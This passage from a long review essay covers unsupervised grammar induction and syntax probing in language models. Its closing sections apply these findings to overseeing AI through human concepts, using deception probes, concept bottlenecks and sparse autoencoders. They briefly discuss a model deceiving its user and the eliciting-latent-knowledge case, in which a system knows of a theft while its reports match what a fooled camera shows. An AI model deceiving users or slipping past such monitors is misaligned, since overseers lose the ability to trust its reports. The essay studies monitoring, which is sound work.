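
- **StructFormer** learns to fill in hidden words. One part of it estimates which words depend on which, and this limits how much the words can influence each other in later layers.
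- **UDGN** (Unsupervised Dependency Graph Network) does the same, but finds the links with a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions.
- **GPST** (Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer) builds a binary tree of constituents and learns to generate the sentence together with its tree.

Arps and colleagues trained three copies of each of three model designs on about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of English. Copies of the same design had the same text and settings but started from different weights and were trained on the text in a different order. In all three designs, the structures the models found varied significantly between copies.

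| Design | Measure | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructFormer | Words linked to the previous word (%) | 48.2 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| StructFormer | Words linked to the next word (%) | 31.8 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| UDGN | Words linked to the previous word (%) | 18.2 | 13.9 | 13.0 |
| UDGN | Words linked to the next word (%) | 49.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| GPST | F1 with left-branching trees | 16.4 | 29.9 | 39.8 |
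| GPST | F1 with right-branching trees | 21.0 | 14.1 | 11.5 |

The first copy of StructFormer linked words to the previous word more often than to the next, and the third did the reverse. GPST's first copy leaned slightly towards right-branching trees, while its third leaned clearly towards left-branching ones. UDGN's copies had similar tendencies, but their links could still differ, since two copies can each link half of their words to the next word without those being the same words.

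The structures changed most in the first 20,000 training steps. After 50,000 steps they changed little between checkpoints, although the models' predictions kept improving. Each copy seems to develop its own structure early and keep it, much as de Marcken's grammars did.

GPST came closest to linguists' analyses. The trees from its third copy scored between 38 and 43 F1 against those of a supervised parser, depending on how Arps and colleagues treated the parser's flat phrases. StructFormer and UDGN matched only about 14% to 26% of the parser's dependencies, partly because they assign each word's head separately, and fewer than 7% of the results formed a connected structure.

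Arps and colleagues also tested grammatical knowledge directly with pairs such as "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie", where a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. An ordinary transformer with no parser chose correctly in 76.3% of pairs. StructFormer scored 73.5%, GPST 72.4% and UDGN 69.8%. GPST beat the transformer on a few kinds of grammar, including subject-verb agreement (87.6% against 85.6%). Overall, though, a model could learn which sentences are grammatical at least as well without building an explicit tree.

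### Artificial languages with a known structure

English sentences have no undisputed correct structure, so Arps and colleagues repeated the comparison on languages made of nested brackets. In "( [ ] ) { }", the square brackets form a unit inside the round ones, and it is clear which bracket closes which. Three of the languages had one, two and 64 types of bracket, respectively. In a fourth, some brackets could pair with more than one type, much as "fish" can be singular or plural. The table gives the percentage of the true links or groups that each design found, from its worst copy to its best.

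| Language | StructFormer, links | UDGN, links | GPST, groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 3–6 | 8 | 46–50 |
| Two types | 7–17 | 62–67 | 66–80 |
| 64 types | 8 | 72–84 | 88–89 |
| Flexible types | 4–8 | 48–78 | 59–68 |

On strings no longer than those in training, every model was almost perfect at distinguishing correct strings from corrupted ones. StructFormer's structures were nonetheless almost unrelated to the true ones, because it often spread its probability nearly evenly over all possible links. A model could therefore succeed at the task without finding the right structure. With more types of bracket, GPST and UDGN found more of the true structure, and separately trained copies of GPST produced more similar structures. This fits the convergence view's prediction that richer text should leave fewer equally good structures to choose between.

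Copies can also agree on the wrong structure. In the language with flexible brackets, two copies of UDGN shared 82% of their links but found only 48% and 50% of the true ones. The third copy agreed less with the other two but found 78% of the true links.

Agreement between models was a better guide in a larger experiment. In *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, Kemal and Lieck trained a network to compress each sentence into a single vector by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces. They expected grammatical merges to compress best. Their artificial grammar had 19 words and produced sentences of two to eight words. Of these sentences, 63% had more than one valid tree, so they counted any tree the grammar allowed as correct.

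Four groups of 24 copies of the network were trained on the same sentences. Depending only on the seed, a copy produced valid trees for anywhere from 1% to 100% of new sentences. The median for each group fell between 24% and 55%, compared with 42% for the right-branching rule. Changing the size of the network's vectors, the learning rate and other settings did not remove the variation. But copies that agreed more with the others usually produced valid trees more often, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

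The best copies found many of the same constituents but still combined them into different trees, because many sentences had several valid trees. In one group, Kemal and Lieck chose the most popular tree for each sentence among the eight most typical copies, and only 62% of the chosen trees were valid. When they instead built each tree by a vote on individual constituents, 89% were valid.

A model can compress sentences well without learning a good grammar, as one copy's later training showed. At first, the copy produced valid trees for every test sentence but could reconstruct only 6% of the sentences exactly from their single vectors. After Kemal and Lieck trained it for longer with a higher learning rate, it reconstructed 85%, but only 33% of its trees were valid.

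### Parsers of the same kind and of different kinds

Parsers trained on real English agree with each other more than most of these networks do. Shayegh and colleagues compared three copies of the DIORA network and found an F1 of 74 to 75 between them. When they compared DIORA with a variant, S-DIORA, and with the compound PCFG, agreement was lower, at 56 to 64, although all the parsers scored between 59 and 61 against the treebank. Some of the agreement between copies therefore comes from their shared design, and only the rest can be due to the text.

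The parsers therefore agreed with one another about as much as they agreed with linguists. The comparison slightly understates how well they match linguists, because binary trees can match each other perfectly but can score at most about 84 against the treebank. A score of 60 is about 71% of that maximum. On this evidence, an unsupervised parser agrees with the treebank at least as much as it agrees with an unsupervised parser of another design.

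Park and Kim found the same pattern with three other parsers. But they used a stricter measure, the number of constituents two sets of trees share divided by the number that occur in either. Copies of the same parser overlapped by 39% to 56%, and different parsers by 33% to 39%. These overlaps correspond to F1 scores of roughly 56 to 72 for copies of the same parser and 49 to 56 for different parsers.

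Park and Kim also showed that a few runs can be misleading. A grammar with 4,500 phrase symbols had a published score of 64.1, but over 32 seeds they got an average of 57.4, with a standard deviation of 6.0 and a best run of 66.8. With only 30 phrase symbols, the standard deviation was 3.1. Adding symbols raised the average score but made the result depend more on the seed.

Parsers seem to score more consistently across runs when they have a better starting point. In *Error Diversity Matters*, Shayegh, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran several dependency parsers five times each. The scores of three parsers had standard deviations of 3.4 to 4.5 points, even after the researchers used labelled sentences to discard the worst three-quarters of those parsers' runs. Three others had standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.6 points and also scored higher. These started from a grammar based on general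 linguistic knowledge, such as which word classes tend to depend on which. They also differed from the others in design, so the starting grammar may not explain all of the difference. Any stability it does explain came partly from knowledge that people supplied.

### When sentences are enough to identify the trees

Mathematical work on grammar learning separates two questions that experiments tend to mix: whether the sentences contain enough information to identify the grammar, and whether an algorithm can find it. A type of grammar is identifiable if unlimited text would narrow the possibilities to a finite number, ignoring exceptional cases and differences only in how categories are labelled.

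*Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees* (Hsu, Kakade and Liang, 2012) presents a computer test for whether text alone can identify a grammar. The test picks a grammar at random and calculates how a small change in each rule would affect the probability of every sentence. If some combination of changes leaves all these probabilities unchanged, infinitely many grammars produce the same text, and no amount of it can tell them apart.

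A small example based on one of their dependency models shows how this happens. The grammar generates two-word sentences by choosing a head and a dependent and putting the head first or second with equal probability. If the head is always "bark" and the dependent is always "dogs", it produces "dogs bark" half the time and "bark dogs" the other half. A grammar with the head and dependent swapped produces the same sentences in the same proportions, but every link points the opposite way.

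Longer sentences can resolve this kind of tie. Hsu and colleagues found that their dependency models become identifiable once sentences have at least three words, even if the learner knows only how often each pair of words occurs in each pair of positions. But general PCFGs were not identifiable from sentences of three, four or five words, even with unlimited text, and Hsu and colleagues believe the same is true at every length. PCFGs became identifiable when the left and right parts of a phrase were independent given the phrase's category.

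In these models the shape of the tree is random and does not depend on the categories in it, so the results do not apply directly to the grammars in most experiments. One of the large neural grammars also treats the two parts of a phrase as independent, but its scores still vary between runs. Even if assuming independence makes the grammar identifiable, the algorithm may not find the right one.

Other results also depend on restrictions. According to *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), Clark and Yoshinaka showed in 2013 that a learner can identify substitutable languages from enough example sentences. In these languages, two phrases that can replace each other in one sentence can do so in every sentence. Natural languages are not this regular. For example, "they" and "dogs" are often interchangeable, but "the two dogs" is grammatical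 and "the two they" is not. Clark and Fijalkow's *Consistent Unsupervised Estimators for Anchored PCFGs* (2020) presents estimators that get closer to the right grammar as the amount of text grows, but only for probabilistic grammars in which every category has some word that belongs to it alone.

Cohen and Smith (2012) calculated how much text a learner would need if it could always find the best-fitting grammar, but they also proved that finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. *Learning of Structurally Unambiguous Probabilistic Grammars* (Nitay, Fisman and Ziv-Ukelson, 2020) describes an algorithm that recovers both the rules and their probabilities for one class of grammars. However, the algorithm requires answers to queries about sentence structure, which unlabelled text does not provide.

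### Poor search or too little information in the text

If poor search causes the disagreement, runs with worse trees should also fit the text worse, as in de Marcken's experiment, and a better search should make the runs' trees more similar. If the text doesn't determine the structure, runs should fit it about equally well and still disagree.

Large neural grammars look more like the second case. Across Park and Kim's 32 seeds, how well a grammar fit the text was almost unrelated to its parse score. They also steered grammars towards different sets of trees during training and measured fit as the text's negative log probability, where lower is better.

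| Trees used to steer the grammar | F1 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Left-branching | 8.9 | 116.5 |
| Right-branching | 39.7 | 116.1 |
| Random | 34.9 | 113.5 |
| From the grammar with 4,500 phrase symbols | 65.3 | 113.4 |
| From a grammar that keeps track of head words | 64.7 | 111.5 |

Grammars steered towards random trees fit the text as well as grammars steered towards the trees of a good unsupervised parser, although their F1 was 30 points lower. Grammars steered towards trees that always branch in one direction fit the text less well. Fitting the text also seems to have moved the first group of grammars away from random trees, since they scored 34.9 and random trees score only about 18. The need to fit the text therefore limits which trees a grammar can use, but many different trees remain possible.

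A learner that uses more of the evidence may have fewer possible structures to choose from. When Chen and colleagues added their paraphrase measure to the training of one English grammar, the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.3 to 1.0 points and the average F1 rose from 53.4 to 66.6. The higher F1 is a better sign than the greater consistency that the extra evidence was the right kind, because Park and Kim's random trees also reduced the variation between runs.

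Both causes are present in Kemal and Lieck's experiment, where the true grammar is known. Some copies produced almost no valid trees, although other copies found a grammar in the same sentences, so the cause must be poor search or an unsuitable training goal. The successful copies disagreed because they chose different correct analyses of the same sentences. The final models, trained on the selected copies' combined trees, scored 78 F1 against the trees that had generated the sentences but 98 against the closest valid trees, so nearly all of the remaining difference came from choosing another valid tree.

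English probably lies between these extremes. Copies of DIORA agree too well for the structure to be arbitrary, but a quarter of their constituents differ, and more differ when the design changes. The convergence view therefore has better support for individual phrases than for complete trees. Arps and colleagues do not settle which constructions produce stable structures in English. If the stable ones are mainly those with common substitutes, such as noun phrases, that would support the explanation Klein and Manning gave for their model's success.

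## Syntax that can be read out of models with labels but not found without them

Without labelled trees, researchers have recovered only part of linguists' syntax from language models. The trees that Kim and colleagues read out of XLNet scored 40 F1. Hoover and colleagues linked the words that most help a model predict each other, which recovered fewer than half of the treebank's dependencies.

Labels make syntax much easier to recover from a network. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 32 language models. A probe is a small model that learns from labelled examples to read a property, here the parse, from a network's internal vectors. Even in the largest T5 model they tested, where most layers gave poor results, the probe on the best layer found more than 70% of the links. Hoover and colleagues used a slightly different version of the dependencies,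 but that difference is probably too small to explain the gap. Either the networks represent syntax in a form that unsupervised methods miss, or the probes learn much of it from the labels.

### The structural probe

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (co-creator of the constituent-context model) introduced the structural probe in 2019. It treats a parse as a set of distances, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "Payrolls suddenly fell", both "payrolls" and "suddenly" depend on "fell", so each is one link from "fell" and they are two links from each other, although they are next to each other in the sentence.

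A network represents each word with a vector h, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The probe multiplies every vector by the same matrix B. Training adjusts B so that, for every pair of words i and j,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

The left side is the squared straight-line distance between the two words after B transforms their vectors. Training minimises the average difference between the two sides over the sentences of a treebank. To parse a new sentence, a program links the closest pairs of words first and skips any link that would close a loop.

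Suppose a network represented each word by three numbers: (1, 0, 5) for "payrolls", (0, 1, 2) for "suddenly" and (0, 0, 9) for "fell". A matrix that keeps only the first two numbers gives exactly the right distances.

| Pair | Links apart | Squared distance, original vectors | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| payrolls, fell | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| suddenly, fell | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| payrolls, suddenly | 2 | 11 | 2 |

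The original vectors would link "payrolls" to both other words, because the third number outweighs the first two. After B is applied, both links go to "fell". Squaring the distances makes this possible for any tree. With ordinary distances, a word could not have three dependents each one unit away and two units from each other. Squaring allows this because every link can have its own direction at right angles to the others, so the squared distances add up along the path.

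The example also suggests why labels help so much. The vectors contained the syntax from the start, but nothing marked the first two numbers as syntax and the third as something else, such as the word's topic. A method that compares whole vectors mixes the syntax with everything else, while training on a treebank's labels can separate it out.

Other studies have varied the language and the type of tree. The thesis *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes one in which a single probe recovered tree distances in many languages from multilingual BERT, so the model seems to represent their syntax in a common form. It also describes a comparison of two annotation schemes that differ in which words count as heads. BERT and ELMo fitted one scheme better than the other in most languages. The models may be closer to some human analyses than to others, or one scheme's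 trees may be easier for a probe to fit.

Distance alone cannot show which of two linked words is the head, or whether a noun is a verb's subject or its object. The polar probe in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) also learns a linear map, but it captures this information by using the direction of the line between two words as well as its length. Lines from verbs to their subjects should point in one direction, and lines from verbs to their objects in another.

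### Where the probes go wrong

Average scores on ordinary text can hide systematic mistakes. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, therefore tested both probes on 80,000 artificial sentences as well as ordinary ones. They read the vectors of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT, and checked whether the probes linked each verb to its subject. The artificial sentences varied in how far apart the two words were and how deep in the tree they were:

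- **Extra adverbs:** "The mouse quickly and silently moves."
- **Prepositional phrases:** "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves."
- **Clauses inside clauses:** "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves."
- **Clauses at the end:** "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves."

The probes found links far more accurately than either the untransformed vectors or a rule based only on how close words are. But their accuracy still depended heavily on closeness. A distance of three words between subject and verb lowered it by about 40 percentage points. Links deep in the tree were also harder to find, and in ordinary text the probes did no better than the untransformed vectors at a depth of ten. Distance mattered more than depth where the two conflicted. In the third type of sentence, the deepest subject is right next to its verb ("the fox protects"), and the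 probes found that link more easily than the shallower ones.

When a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. It made more mistakes when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. People also make agreement errors when another noun comes between subject and verb, but they have little trouble understanding such a short sentence.

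Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, so the probe may learn a bias towards short links. The network may encode syntax in a curved form that a linear map distorts, or it may not represent the sentence correctly.

### Reading syntax or learning it

A probe trained on labelled trees could do some of the parsing itself. For instance, it might learn that "the" usually attaches to a noun just after it, and use the network's vectors only to identify the words. Researchers keep probes small to limit this, but according to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), the main difference between a probe and an ordinary parser is what the researcher wants from it.

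In 2019 Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking probes with control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary label unrelated to grammar. If a probe learns these labels easily, it can memorise words, so its success on real grammar means less. Agarwal and colleagues cite this work as evidence that linear probes pass the test, which makes pure memorisation an unlikely explanation for their success.

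*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* uses a harder test, with sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", where invented words replace meaningful ones but the grammar remains clear. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite it as evidence that probes do not generalise to such sentences, so some of the probes' accuracy on real text must depend on familiar words. In their own tests, however, a word's predictability made little difference. The results may be compatible, because an unexpected real word still has a familiar part of speech, unlike an invented one.

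Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models whose syntax is easier to read out are also better at grammar. They measured grammatical performance with 67 sets of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Across the 32 models, the structural probe's accuracy explained about 5% of the variation in performance, and the relationship was not statistically significant. A probe that also had to identify the head of each link predicted performance no better.

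Probe accuracy was significantly related to performance on only one of 13 kinds of grammar, the agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. That may be a coincidence, because a control probe that measured only similarity of meaning between words also predicted performance on one kind, irregular word forms.

The probe's success on the link that matters most for a sentence pair was no better a guide to whether the model got the pair right. In three of four difficult tests, the two matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. These results are a reason not to treat probe accuracy as a measure of grammatical knowledge. They are weaker evidence that the two are unrelated, because the models' overall grammar scores were all fairly high and varied little.

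### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A network may contain information that never affects its predictions. Researchers test for this by changing part of the network's internal state and checking whether its predictions change accordingly. In an early example mentioned by Agarwal and colleagues, Tucker and others altered the information that a probe had identified. The predictions sometimes changed as expected, but not consistently across models or probes.

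In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. An attention head is the component that produces one attention pattern, and these four usually draw on the subject when the model reaches a verb. Timkey and Linzen used 48 sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" would suit the flower and "made" would suit the bed. They forced the four heads to draw only on "bed" when the model reached the verb. If these heads determine which noun the model treats as the subject, the model should prefer "made".

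They scored the model's preference on a scale set by two simpler sentences:

σ = (P − P_bed) / (P_flower − P_bed)

P is the probability of "blooming" when "made" is the only alternative. P_flower is that probability after "The flower is", and P_bed is that probability after "The bed is". A score of 1 means the model treats the flower as the subject, and a score of 0 means it treats the bed as the subject. If P_flower were 90% and P_bed 10%, a model with a score of 0.72 would choose "blooming" about 68% of the time.

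The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject. Redirecting the four heads did not affect this score significantly more than redirecting four random ones, but it did on a second measure, which covered all possible next words. The model may also represent the subject elsewhere, or the heads may have mattered more earlier in training. Timkey and Linzen tested one small, old model on a single construction, but their result shows that a component can track a human category closely without controlling the behaviour that depends on it.

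The unaltered GPT-2, which scored 0.94, chose the right subject in the same kind of sentence that the polar probe got wrong. Although the studies used different models, this makes it more likely that at least some of the errors came from the probe rather than the network.

Other experiments search for the relevant part of the vectors instead of starting from a component that looks syntactic. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes distributed alignment search, which learns to rotate the vectors so that one direction carries the feature of interest. It then replaces the value in that direction with the value from another sentence. If the direction carries grammatical number, copying its value from "The dogs" to "The dog" should make the model predict "bark" instead of "barks".

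Several studies of this general kind report that models reuse the same machinery for related constructions:

- *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) examines sentences in which an early word stands in for a missing phrase, as "what" does in "I know what the dog chased". It reports structure common to different constructions of this type.
- *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a similar overlap for agreement. Mitchell and Bowers had found almost no overlap in the weights that an older network used for different sentences.
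- *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) tests whether changes to the representations of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, follow sentence structure or just word order. Every test produced at least some of the pattern that structure predicts, but in some the pattern was much less clear.

*Filling in the Mechanisms* also describes work by Boguraev and others in which interventions had stronger effects when the two sentences' subjects were both animate or both inanimate. The model's grammatical category therefore seems to be partly tied to meaning.

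Distributed alignment search also learns from labels, so it could create an effect instead of finding one. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) controls for this by training interventions on random labels. Before any intervention, its models were at least 90% accurate on 115 of 128 sentence templates, so they had grammatical abilities to explain.

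### Comparing models with people

Behavioural tests can compare models with people without a probe. In Liu and colleagues' deletion task, people and ChatGPT both tended to remove whole constituents after seeing one example, and inferred similar rules. In the example, the deleted words were a noun phrase directly after a verb. When the new sentence had a noun phrase inside a prepositional phrase, as in "for the future", English speakers usually removed the whole prepositional phrase, while Chinese speakers working in Chinese more often removed only the noun phrase. ChatGPT showed the same difference between the languages, as did Chinese speakers when they worked in English. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results in a more general version of the task.

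The *Peer Review File* (2025) for the published study reports a result directly relevant to de Marcken's "walking on ice". People were more likely to remove only the noun phrase, leaving the verb and preposition together, when the two formed a common combination such as "look at" rather than a less common one such as "happen on". People and ChatGPT tended to do this in the same sentences. Both seem to treat "look at" as something like a unit, although the standard analysis groups "at" with the noun phrase. A grouping such as "fell in" may therefore be closer to how people group words than the treebank suggests.

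One referee suspected that people were applying grammar they had learned at school. Liu and colleagues replied that people did not improve over the course of the task, as they might have if they had gradually recognised it as a grammar exercise. *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025), the study's supplement, confirms that the rate at which people removed constituents stayed about the same across all 24 trials. They could still have relied on school grammar from the first trial.

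To check whether ChatGPT had memorised annotated text, Liu and colleagues tested it on meaningless sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval". ChatGPT still deleted constituents more often than other runs of words, but it often refused to answer. The referee took the lower rate of constituent deletions on these sentences as a sign that word meanings and syntax interact in the model. The wording of the instructions also affected ChatGPT much more than people.

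Models can match people's answers without processing sentences as people do. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews tests on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". In a 2022 study, language models were almost perfect at choosing "holds" when "near the cabinet" was absent, but did worse than chance when it was present. Andrew Lampinen later pointed out that people in such experiments receive instructions, while the models had received none. With two example sentences in the prompt, a model with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and one with 70 billion did better in almost every case. Lappin attributes the advantage to memory, because a language model can refer back to any earlier word and a person cannot.

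*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (An, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with recordings from electrodes in the brains of 26 Chinese speakers. The participants heard four syllables a second. Every two syllables formed a phrase and every four a sentence, so brain activity that follows phrases should repeat twice a second, and activity that follows sentences once a second. An and colleagues looked for the same rhythms in the models and found units that followed phrases, sentences or both. Gemma 2 resembled the brain more than its predecessor did, but Llama 3.1 resembled it less than Llama 2 did. These results don't clearly support the idea that models become more like people as they improve.

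A model's agreement with linguists also varies by language and construction. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 rate the acceptability of sentences. For questions like "Which book did John read and Mary review?" and ungrammatical versions of them, its ratings matched linguists' expectations for 83% of English items and 29% of Norwegian ones. It made no mistakes in English on two other constructions.

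### Asking a model for the parse

The simplest approach is to ask a language model to write out the tree. When Chen and colleagues tried this, GPT-4o-mini scored only 30 in French and 34 in German, in addition to its low scores in English and Chinese. In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), the larger GPT-4o found only 12.4% of the correct dependency links, compared with 91.3% for a standard supervised parser, and its answers often did not form a valid tree. Yet it gave 89.6% of words the right part of speech.

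Much of the difficulty seems to be in producing the required format. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) gives a model a few treebank sentences with their trees, and a hint when its answer adds, drops or changes a word. Two versions of the method scored about 83. The examples also show the annotators' conventions, which an unsupervised parser is never given.

Results also depend on how specific the request is. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* describes a test in which GPT-4 checked parses of 20 sentences containing an ambiguous prepositional phrase. It was right 50% of the time when asked for general criticism and 95% of the time when directed to the phrase.

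Models that reason before answering do better. The February 2025 version of *Large Linguistic Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI's o1 far outperformed GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 at linguistic analysis, including drawing syntax trees. The best models are now well ahead of o1, so they probably do better still.

A high score would still be weak evidence about how a model groups words when it is not parsing. Language models learn from text that includes grammar textbooks and linguistics papers, so they can parse by applying that knowledge, much as a student does in an exam. Liu and colleagues found signs that this ability is separate from how a model otherwise groups words. ChatGPT's accuracy when it wrote out a sentence's tree was not strongly related to the accuracy of the tree implied by its deletions. The implied trees were also better than the written ones at explaining which words people removed.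 Low scores are also inconclusive, since most people speak fluently but could not draw a parse tree.

### How far each route supports convergence

Probes support a modest version of the convergence view. Networks trained without parses represent most of linguists' dependencies in a form that a linear map can recover. But researchers fit that map to the labels in a treebank. The same vectors might contain other groupings that are just as easy to recover but that no linguist has described, and a probe can't find those without labelled examples. Probing can therefore show that a human category is present, but not that it is one of the main categories the network uses.

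Interventions provide stronger evidence where they work, because they show that something close to a human category affects the model's predictions. So far they have mostly tested single features, such as agreement or the link between "what" and a missing phrase, rather than whole trees. The deletion task covers whole trees and is the best evidence about a model's own groupings, but its examples always removed a constituent, and ChatGPT matched people much less closely in Chinese. Asking a model for a parse adds little, because it mainly tests what the model has learned about linguistics.

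Together, these results make it less likely that unsupervised methods score low because networks lack human syntax. More plausibly, networks contain much of it alongside many other regularities, and researchers have trouble picking it out unless they already know what to look for.

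## What the record implies for overseeing AI through human concepts

Concepts that matter for safety may be as hard to find without labels as syntax. Concept-based oversight means checking or steering an AI system by finding human concepts in its internal activations. For example, an operator might want a warning whenever a model deceives its user, even if the answer looks innocent.

### Three forms of concept-based oversight

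The most direct way to oversee an AI through human concepts is to train a probe on the model's activations in labelled cases of deception and honesty. This assumes that the network represents deception in a form a simple classifier can read, that the labels are correct, and that whatever separates the training cases will also separate later ones. If all the deceptive examples involved money and the honest ones did not, the probe might only detect money.

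Engineers can also design a model that has to base its predictions on named concepts. A concept bottleneck model for X-rays might first estimate whether a joint has bone spurs and whether it has narrowed, then diagnose arthritis from those estimates alone. A doctor can inspect the estimates and correct a wrong one. The design assumes that people can list in advance the concepts a task requires. It also assumes that each estimate carries information only about the concept it is named for, although training can encode other useful information in the same number.

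A sparse autoencoder needs neither labels nor a list. It learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction d belongs to one feature, and the feature's strength z is zero for most inputs. Training makes the sum as close to x as possible while keeping the number of active features small. A person or a language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature, for example "legal citations". The assumption is that features that reconstruct x well are also concepts that the network uses and people recognise.

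### Translating a model's categories into ours

All of these methods need some correspondence between a model's categories and ours. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described the difficulty under the name "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information it represents internally. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might represent the theft internally and still correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond.

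Suppose engineers train a second network, the reporter, to answer "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's activations, using cases where people know the answer. One possible reporter translates the system's information about the diamond into human terms. Another predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. The two give the same answers in every training case and differ only when the camera fools people, and nobody can correctly label those cases. Carroll and Charniak's toy corpus had the same problem on a small scale, since two grammars fit it equally well.

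Ontology identification is the task of correctly translating a system's categories into ours when the two may differ. In the worst case, the system tracks the vault's atoms and has nothing that corresponds to a diamond. The natural abstraction hypothesis would make that case unlikely, because "diamond" is a useful summary of many atoms, so a good predictor should have something close to it. But "what a person would believe" is also a useful summary for a system that deals with people. Even if the hypothesis is true, researchers would still have to determine which of the two concepts they had found.

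### Features and induced trees

Grammar induction is a small version of this translation problem in which results can be checked against known answers. Sparse autoencoders relate to human concepts much as unsupervised parsers relate to phrases.

| | Grammar induction | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Sentences | A model's activations |
| Training goal | High probability of the text | Accurate reconstruction with few active features |
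| Result | Induced trees | Features |
| Human standard | Treebank | Usually only names added afterwards |
| Trivial baseline | Right-branching rule | Random directions or word counts |
| Labelled alternative | Supervised parser | Probe |

Neither training goal includes the human categories, and both can favour others. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every combination, but two must be active at a time. With nine features, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. A large dictionary may therefore have a feature for "blue square" but none for "blue", much as de Marcken's simplest grammar grouped "walking on" because that saved bits.

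Some distinctions are also missing from the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that learns only by reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

The parallel with grammar induction is too pessimistic in one respect, because a sparse autoencoder can find a human concept along with many alien ones. A tree that contains "fell in" cannot also contain "in September", but the autoencoder's dictionary can contain "blue", "square" and "blue square" at once.

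### Whether features recur across training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied the seed test to sparse autoencoders. They trained two, each with 32,768 features, on activations from Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both used the same data in the same order, and only the seed differed.

Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. They did this once with the directions that detect features and once with the directions that rebuild the activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Only 42% of features were shared. In autoencoders with about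 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a feature can have a sensible name and still depend on the random seed. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in another run responded to short strings inside longer words.

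Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. More data also helps. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of features closely matched those of the full run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Autoencoders trained on far less data still had reconstruction close to that of the full run, so reconstruction is a poor guide to whether more data would change the features. Similarly, grammars that produce very different trees can fit text about equally well.

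In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found features to be more reproducible. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. Their autoencoders had half as many features as Paulo and Belrose's, and their matching rule was less strict, which may explain part of the difference.

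Removing the stable features from the reconstruction made GPT-2's predictions much worse, whereas removing four times as many unstable features had only a modest effect. The word "phrase" appeared in 32% of automatic descriptions of stable features but only 4% of those of unstable features, which more often mentioned fragments of words. The patterns that recur most consistently across runs seem to be the ones that most affect GPT-2's predictions, and some of these are syntactic.

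The unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Different runs may have divided up the same information in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the most stable features of several runs. After some further training, these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary autoencoders did. Shayegh and colleagues' combined parsers had similarly benefited from agreement between runs.

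### Which features should recur

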